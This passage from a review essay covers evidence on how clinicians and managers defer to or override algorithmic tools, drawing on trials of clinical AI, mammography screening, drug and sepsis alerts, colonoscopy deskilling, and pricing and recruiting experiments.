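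The reductions were much smaller in the first month, at 6 per cent for diagnosis and 4 per cent for treatment, and both could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the larger effect to the coaching and feedback that Penda then introduced, but by March the tool was also more reliable and clinicians had more practice with it. Penda did not randomise which clinicians received coaching and feedback, so the study cannot separate these causes. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it may better indicate what other clinics could expect.

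The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red in at least one category fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts. It stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among the others, for whom the tool ran silently. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learnt to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may also have learnt what to type to avoid a red result. Some habits, such as recording vital signs, would both prevent mistakes and avoid red results.

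Deference is harder to measure once clinicians have learned what the model tends to recommend. A clinician who has started prescribing to match those recommendations will receive few alerts and will appear to agree with the model independently.

The clinicians with the fewest unresolved alerts went from leaving alerts unresolved in 20 per cent of visits to leaving none by the end of the study. The value of resolving an alert depended on its subject. Doctors found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the last treatment check was red and 34 per cent where it was green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29 per cent for red and 31 per cent for green, so a red alert about tests did not predict that doctors would find an error.

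Both Penda studies had authors with an interest in the result. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, funded the Korom study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis. Nearly all of that study's authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The later trial was more independent of OpenAI than of Penda. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, though OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for building the tool. Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, who led the earlier study, are also authors on the trial and hold stock options in Penda.

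### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

Korom and colleagues also asked patients how they felt eight days after their visit. Only about 39 per cent answered. Among those who did, 3.8 per cent of the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant.

Most errors that doctors find in notes probably do not cause a treatment failure. The error reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply that doctors found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. Yet in the later trial, treatment failed for only 2 per cent of patients. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out that many primary-care patients have conditions that clear up by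 themselves. These patients may recover even after a poor decision.

If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13 per cent of those errors regardless of how serious they were, the failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.75 per cent. Detecting a change that small would take roughly 130,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The trial could therefore have missed the benefit expected from the earlier study. The benefit could be larger if the tool mainly prevents dangerous errors, as the red alerts are meant to do, or smaller if many failures are unrelated to the clinician's decisions.

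Better ratings may also partly reflect better notes. By the end of the Korom study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. If a clinician asks about allergies but does not record the answer, a doctor reading the notes may count this as an error. The tool can correct the record without changing the patient's care. This may help explain why history-taking showed the largest improvement.

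Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7 per cent in the doctors' ratings. The researchers suggest that a model may rate notes more favourably when clinicians have revised them in response to another model. The doctors often disagreed with one another about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created the apparent improvement.

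Patient outcomes can also be misleading. In the Korom study, 7.9 per cent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got one. A clinician who follows the tool's advice to withhold antibiotics may therefore appear to have done worse. The later trial reduced this problem by counting inappropriate prescriptions as treatment failures. But 14 days of follow-up is too short to see most of the harm from untreated high blood pressure, or from the antibiotic resistance that needless prescriptions encourage.

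### One radiologist or two

Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

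Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 without it (roughly 93). The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, but the 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

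AI-supported screening also detected more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0) and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Standard screening requires two readings per woman, so this reduction implies about 1.1 in the AI group. About one woman in eight would then have had her scan read by a second radiologist.

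Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support, up from 73.8 per cent without it. It correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups, as epocrates reports. The share of cancers caught can rise without fewer being missed, because it is the number of detected cancers divided by the total of detected and interval cancers (6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI support). AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2.

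Most of the additional cancers, then, would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them earlier could still improve treatment, though some might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI cannot show how often radiologists deferred to the software. A radiologist may look harder at a scan with a high score and less carefully at one with a low score, which no second radiologist will read. If this happened often enough to outweigh the software's help, interval cancers should have increased, and they did not. Radiologists in MASAI could have followed wrong suggestions as readily as those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and still done better overall, if the software was right more often. Separating the effects of routing and advice would require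 another group in which the software's scores determined how many radiologists read each scan, but the radiologists did not see its scores or marks.

### Certified diagnostic software

Prof. Valmed, a language-model system for doctors, received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, so companies and hospitals there can use it as a medical product. *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (MedPage Today, September 2026) reported on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of the software by Johannes Knitza and colleagues. The trial recruited 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of whom specialised in rheumatology. It tested them on three written cases from published reports of rare diseases, not on their own patients.

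Physicians with the software averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those who used their usual resources. They put the right diagnosis first in 33.3 per cent of cases, compared with 35.0 per cent for the other group. They included it in their top three more often (49.2 per cent compared with 39.2 per cent), but this difference could be due to chance.

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy rose from 22.2 per cent without help to 33.3 per cent with the software. In the comparison group, it rose from 23.3 per cent without help to 35.0 per cent with conventional resources. Without this comparison, the software would have appeared to make physicians 11 percentage points more accurate.

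The software alone put the right diagnosis first in 33.3 per cent of cases, the same share as the physicians who used it. Exploratory analyses suggested that over-reliance on the software was substantial and under-reliance uncommon. The matching scores do not prove that the physicians copied its answers. The trial covered only three diseases, so the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. A score of one-third could mean that the software usually solved one case and failed the other two.

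Physicians' average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39 to 57 per cent after they used Prof. Valmed, and it was well above their accuracy both before and after. Physicians with conventional resources were overconfident too, so the software may not have caused the overconfidence. Saving nearly two minutes per case would be useful in a busy clinic if accuracy stayed the same, but a physician who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may wait too long to order another test or ask a specialist.

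## Records and observation of clinical systems in daily use

Clinicians in a trial usually know that researchers are studying them, and most trials end within a few months. In ordinary work, hospital software logs alerts and clinicians' responses for years, including the decisions that tired doctors make at the end of a shift. Researchers can easily count overridden alerts in these logs, but they can seldom tell from them which overrides were mistakes.

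### Medication alerts

In 2020, software at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, issued 7,098 warnings about possible drug interactions in inpatients. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them (92 per cent), as Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. High override rates are common, and *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* cites research with rates between 49 and 96 per cent.

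In many of the overrides in Medina, the doctor kept the prescription but said they would follow the advice. Doctors gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" for 33 per cent of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 27 per cent. The log does not record whether they did, and a hurried doctor may have picked the reason that closed the warning fastest.

Override rates also depend on what the software warns about. In a sample of 46,212 medication alerts, also from Saudi Arabia, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance* found that doctors accepted 71 per cent for outpatients and 78 per cent in the emergency department. One of the most frequent alerts was for exceeding the single-dose maximum, which a doctor can often fix by changing a number.

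*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a much narrower alert, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63 per cent). They accepted 96 per cent when the patient had not taken such a drug before, but only 40 per cent when the patient had. Many doctors presumably expected a patient who had tolerated the drug once to tolerate it again. Past tolerance is relevant evidence, but a higher dose or a new illness could still make the drug dangerous.

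None of these figures shows how many overrides were appropriate. To find out, reviewers would have to examine each case, as a panel did for red alerts in the Kenyan trial. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 warnings are useful, and that two doctors each override 920, a rate of 92 per cent. The careful doctor accepts the 80 useful warnings, while the careless one accepts 80 at random, and so acts on about six useful warnings and misses 74.

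Even a careful doctor can become careless about warnings. A doctor who overrides every warning without reading it will be right 92 per cent of the time, and the useful warnings look like all the others until someone reads them. Ignoring a useful warning often causes no visible harm, because a drug interaction raises the risk of injury without making it certain, so the doctor seldom discovers the mistake. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also overlook warnings that could prevent harm.

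Some alerts are useless to the people who receive them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asked doctors to verify a new patient's home medications before the pharmacist had finished the preceding step. Another was meant for staff admitting patients to hospital, but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Training doctors to take such alerts more seriously would waste their time, while fixing or removing the alerts would make the remaining ones more worth reading.

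### Sepsis warnings

Hospitals also use models to warn of sepsis, because early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for electronic patient records, released a widely used sepsis model in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert. According to earlier research summarised in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the model caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases among admitted patients at standard thresholds, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

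In a hospital where seven of every 100 patients develop sepsis, those rates imply that the model flags about 19 of them. Only about two of the 19 have sepsis, and the model misses the other five cases. Performance varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evaluations ranging from worse than chance to strong.

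*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) explains that part of the problem was the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because of a doctor's suspicion and then alert the same doctor.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 63 per cent when the model used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent with data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to measure how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so 50 per cent would be no better than chance.

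Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023. If most alerts were false and many of the others came after a doctor had already acted, ignoring them may have been a reasonable use of time. But a correct early alert was then unlikely to get a response.

Johns Hopkins developed another sepsis system, TREWS, with continuing help from nurses and intensive-care doctors. A study at several sites found lower mortality, shorter organ failure and earlier antibiotics. *When the algorithm passes the test* gives much of the credit to the clinicians' role in the design, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in training data, target definition and hospital support. Better outcomes among patients whose clinicians confirm an alert promptly would also be hard to interpret, because clinicians may respond fastest when sepsis is obvious or the ward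 is well staffed, and those patients might do better even without an alert.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the original. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 80 to 90 per cent, on scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, so it depends much less than the original on clinicians' suspicions.

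False alarms remain common. To catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the study, the new version would have to flag about 5 per cent of patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 19 per cent at the University of Michigan. Only 20 per cent of the flagged patients at MetroHealth and 13 per cent at Michigan would have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

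The model also actually catches less than 60 per cent of cases, because it cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30 per cent of sepsis visits for this reason. They suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which would reduce interruptions but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. They did not measure how clinicians responded to the alerts or whether fewer patients died.

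### A rarer warning in breast screening

Radiologists in Germany received a much rarer kind of warning in the PRAIM study. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as usual, and each radiologist could choose whether to use AI software.

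The software labelled a mammogram "normal" if the model rated it clearly unsuspicious. If the model rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged the mammogram normal, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this warning the safety net. The table shows the results.

| Step | Number of women |
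|---|---|
| Screened with the AI software | 260,739 |
| Model rated the mammograms highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged them normal and saw the warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Diagnosed with breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48 per cent of the warnings. Of the women they then recalled, 204 (38 per cent) had cancer, compared with 14.5 per cent of all the women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues conclude that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

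Nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 warnings. If cancer was as common among the women whose warnings they rejected as among those whose warnings they accepted, the radiologists dismissed about 219 cancers. If they were good at recognising false alarms, the number could be close to zero. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

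Radiologists also overrode the "normal" label by sending 8,032 of those mammograms to a joint review. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three recalls per cancer when radiologists accepted a warning. Whether finding one cancer justifies recalling 94 women who don't have it is partly a value judgement. Radiologists could see the label in the case list before opening a mammogram, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on those labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor a warning. They may have saved time on easy cases or looked less carefully.

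Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. But the German radiologists in this study chose when to use the software, whereas the Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random. Some radiologists used it for mammograms already labelled normal, then switched to another program with better viewing tools for the suspicious ones. This left more cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical correction for this behaviour. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were an early form confined to the milk ducts, which might never have caused harm.

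### Why some radiologists questioned the output

Logs can show that a radiologist rejected a warning but not how much thought went into the decision. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. They watched more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, which used AI tools to look for lung and breast cancer and to estimate the maturity of children's bones.

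Radiologists in all three departments formed their own view before opening the tool's answer. In most cases the answer differed from theirs, and it never included reasons. Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses. They enlarged the area the tool had marked, moved through neighbouring slices of the scan, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist investigated three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

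The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They each assessed more than 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes for each, and regarded most of the marks as false alarms. One said of the tool's output, "It’s not worth my time to evaluate it". The bone radiologists worked in whole years, while the tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. They had more confidence in their own answers, and could investigate a disagreement with little more than one X-ray and a book of reference images. Looking at the same two images again rarely changed their minds.

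General attitudes to AI do not seem to explain the difference. Radiologists in all three departments were positive about new technology, and junior and senior staff used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to question an output when they expect it to reduce their uncertainty, have time, and have other evidence to examine. With only one tool in each department, the study cannot separate these conditions or rule out differences in tool quality.

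Requiring people to commit to their own judgement before they see a model's advice may not be enough to make them consider that advice. All three departments followed such a rule, but radiologists in two of them largely ignored the output. A log that recorded only whether radiologists had opened the tool would have shown routine use in all three.

The lung radiologists' method took extra time, and Lebovitz and colleagues did not have the long-term patient outcomes needed to show that it led to better diagnoses. The breast radiologists may sometimes have been right to ignore the tool. But in one case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague later judged the area benign. Giving more weight to the absence of a mark might have spared the patient another visit.

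The German radiologists accepted nearly half of their safety-net warnings, perhaps partly because the warnings were rare. They saw one for fewer than one in 100 women, while the US breast radiologists found unexpected marks in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. The tools and hospitals differed in many other ways, but a radiologist who sees one warning a day has time to spend a minute on it. In PRAIM, the median reading time for safety-net cases was 99 seconds.

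### Skill after routine use of AI

Even with enough time, radiologists can question an output only if they still know how to read the scan. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

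Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the software switched AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors continued to do some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

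Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less focused when they worked without AI. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when software marked growths for them. Someone who gets used to waiting for a mark might search less thoroughly when no marks appear.

But the mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill among the doctors. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms, but they did not know why more than a third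 of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The heavier workload might also have tired the doctors.

The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because a loss of skill lowered detection in the groups that worked without it. But a change in patients would also explain why both rates in the second period were below the original one. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

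Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who advised caution about blaming AI alone. Budzyń and colleagues later described their own study as a way to generate hypotheses, in a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter is also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when software takes over part of a task, doctors may redirect their attention, for instance towards exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this shift harmless only if doctors keep enough skill to work when the software fails.

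Later studies have not confirmed the loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment, the less experienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant, but neither group's results after AI was removed differed significantly from its results before AI.

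The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval after AI was removed includes a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland. AI had not helped them find more growths, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also tested doctors after AI had been removed completely, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any lapse in attention may have been temporary. Because the Norwegian study counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

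A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the conditions of the Polish study because its doctors also switched between working with and without AI. *Reply to Henry and East*, a response to critics of the Okumura study, reports that detection without AI did not decline and that the doctors who were best at detection may have learned from the software. However, ordinary experience over the three years could have improved the doctors' skills and hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues also report that trainees who had learned with AI performed better later, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

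Some doctors doubt that losing a skill would matter for long. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Surgical technology later improved, and surgeons often no longer needed to do so. This argument holds if the technology can deal with its own failures. If a hospital relies on doctors to catch what AI misses, they still need the skill that using AI might erode.

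Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 growths and the doctor removes them all. A doctor who can find 70 per cent of growths unaided would find seven of the ten that the AI missed, leaving three. If the doctor's unaided rate fell to 55 per cent, roughly the same proportional fall as in Poland, four or five would remain. The number of missed growths would rise by half even though the AI's accuracy had not changed.

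A less skilled doctor can also make fewer wrong overrides before review lowers overall accuracy. By the break-even rule, if a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors can wrongly override up to 5.6 per cent of its right answers. If the reviewer corrects only 40 per cent of the errors, the limit falls to 4.4 per cent.

Hospitals could easily overlook this decline if they measure performance only with AI switched on. In the colonoscopy example, the doctor's unaided detection falls by 15 percentage points, but detection with AI falls only from 97 to 95.5 per cent. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance both with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

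## Field experiments in firms

A retailer can stop managers from overriding a model for a fortnight and compare the profits, whereas a hospital would hesitate to do the same with doctors because patients could suffer when the model was wrong. Records of ordinary business, such as those from Zara or a Chinese lender, cover longer periods, but managers choose which outputs to override, and those cases may differ from the rest. An experiment can avoid this problem by blocking some overrides at random. Other experiments leave people free to override the model and vary its accuracy or the information shown with its output. They are better evidence of how people use discretion than of whether it improves results.

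### Merchants and store managers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average.

Merchants' overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced profits on mature and declining ones. This pattern fits the reason firms usually give for allowing overrides, which is that managers know things the tool does not. A part for a recently launched car has little sales history for a tool to learn from, but a merchant might know that the part tends to fail after three years. If a brake pad has sold steadily for a decade, its sales history probably reflects most of what the merchant knows.

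The retailer might therefore do best to allow overrides only on growing products. But it would have to identify those products in advance, and a peak in sales is often easier to recognize a year later than when it happens.

Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a chain that installed a recommendation system in some shops and left others unchanged. The system used a moving average of past demand to recommend when to order each item and how much. Store managers could order earlier or later than recommended, or change the quantity.

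With the system, shops reordered at higher stock levels and in smaller amounts. Their service level, a measure of how reliably a shop has items in stock, improved by 2.9 per cent without extra inventory. Managers also spent 36.5 per cent less time on ordering each day.

For popular items, managers often ordered early or increased the recommended quantity. They told the researchers they were anticipating increases in demand that the system had not yet detected. A moving average responds slowly to such increases. If a shop normally sells 20 bottles of water a day and sells 40 on the first day of a heatwave, a seven-day average rises only to about 23. A manager who has seen the weather forecast can anticipate the increase. For slow-selling items, managers more often postponed orders because they worried about excess stock.

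Li and colleagues conclude that managers' discretion complements a basic algorithm. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, an earlier abstract that seems to describe the same experiment, presents that discretion much less favourably. It reports that managers constantly postponed recommended orders, rushed to order when the system recommended nothing, and inflated quantities. It also describes a "compliance trap", in which managers departed from the recommendations when the algorithm was precise and overriding it did the most harm, but were more likely to comply when it was imprecise and their own judgement was most valuable. This was probably because managers relied on themselves when demand was easy to predict and on the system when it was hard to predict. The Kenyan clinicians who skipped AI Consult when a case looked familiar behaved similarly.

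Comparing shops with and without the system cannot show which account is right. Managers with the system were free to ignore its recommendations, so the 2.9 per cent improvement is the combined effect of the recommendations and that freedom. To find out whether overrides increased or reduced the improvement, the chain would have needed another group of shops that had to accept every recommendation.

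### Managers' discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, made a comparison of this kind. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company blocked its managers' price changes. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

Zalando's software forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. An algorithm then chooses the discounts that maximise profit while meeting a revenue target and staying within safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. At the time of the study, their interventions covered about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

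These managers may spot a fashion trend before it appears in the sales data. But the average category contains about 39,000 products, and managers discount a product by the same amount in every country, while the algorithm can set a different price in each.

In both experiments, Zalando randomly selected groups of similar products and blocked managers' discounts on them. The pilot lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of managers' discounts that the company expected to perform worst. The company ranked the discounts by comparing the profit margin it predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at the algorithm's price. The larger experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked managers' discounts regardless of their ranking. The table shows the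 effects of blocking.

| Effect of blocking | Pilot, worst-ranked half | Larger experiment, worst-ranked half | Larger experiment, best-ranked half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | +10.5% | −32% |

The 237 per cent increase is large partly because these products had earned very little at the managers' prices. When Huelden and colleagues divided the pilot's products again by rank, one of the two groups was losing money at those prices. In the larger experiment, blocking the worst-ranked discounts increased profit by only 10.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. It also raised prices about half as much as in the pilot, so the managers had departed less from the algorithm.

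The best-ranked discounts clearly raised profit. Blocking them cut profit by 32 per cent, which means the managers' prices had earned about 47 per cent more than the algorithm's. Across all products that managers had discounted in the larger experiment, blocking reduced profit by 13 per cent, but this could be due to chance.

The company's forecasts could favour a manager's price over the one its own algorithm had chosen. Huelden and colleagues think this happened because the safety limits may stop the algorithm from making a large discount in one week, even if the forecast favours it, whereas a manager can make that change. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, Zalando could gain some of the same profit by relaxing the limits, but it has them because forecasts are unreliable at prices far from those it has already tried.

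The managers' worst discounts probably came more from charging the same price in every country. A coat might need 30 per cent off to sell in Spain and no discount in Finland. When Zalando blocked the managers' discounts, prices for the same product varied more between countries, as one would expect if this were the cause.

The Zalando experiment lasted only two weeks, so the profits it recorded may not include later losses. Managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and blocking the cuts left Zalando with clothes that it might have had to sell more cheaply at the end of the season.

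### Recruiters and the incentive to pay attention

Zalando's managers chose which prices to examine, whereas a recruiter who screens job applicants has to decide on every one but can choose how carefully to read each application. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) presents a model in which a more accurate AI leads to worse decisions because it gives the recruiter less reason to read carefully.

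In the model, an applicant is either good or poor, and the AI gives each one a score *s* between 0 and 1. The scores of good applicants follow the density *as*^(*a*−1), and those of poor applicants follow *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1). The number *a* measures the AI's precision. When *a* is 1, the score is useless, and as *a* rises, good applicants' scores move towards 1 and poor applicants' towards 0. If a share *p* of all applicants are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an applicant with score *s* is good:

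*P* = *ps*^(*a*−1) ÷ [*ps*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter can act on this probability or study the application. Studying it always reveals the right answer but takes effort *C*, measured as a share of the value of a right decision. If *P* is 0.95, a recruiter who accepts the applicant without studying the application will be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Studying it is then worthwhile only if *C* is less than 0.05. In general, the recruiter studies an application only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

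A more precise AI moves *P* closer to 0 or 1, so the recruiter studies fewer applications. The AI makes fewer errors, but the recruiter catches a smaller share of them. The example in the table compares an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time with one that is right 85 per cent of the time, when half of the applicants are good.

| Cost of effort | AI accuracy | Applications not studied, per 100 | Wrong decisions, per 100 |
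|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 51 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 60 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 80 | 7.1 |

When studying an application takes little effort, the better AI leads to more wrong decisions, because the recruiter would otherwise have studied most of the applications. The better AI reduces errors when studying takes a lot of effort, since the recruiter would have skipped most applications anyway. In this example, the effect reverses when the effort required is about 0.2.

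The recruiter prefers the better AI in both cases because it saves effort. An employer who cares only about errors would prefer the worse AI when effort is a small burden. The employer could instead keep the better AI and pay a larger bonus for accuracy, which would lower *C* by making each right decision worth more to the recruiter.

Dell'Acqua tested the model with 181 freelance recruiters, who were paid their usual hourly rates plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so each decision had a right answer.

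Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, whose accuracy was about 75, about 85 and more than 99 per cent. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They received feedback on the first 12 résumés. The results below cover the other 32 and are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| AI | Right decisions | Agreement with the AI | Seconds per résumé |
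|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

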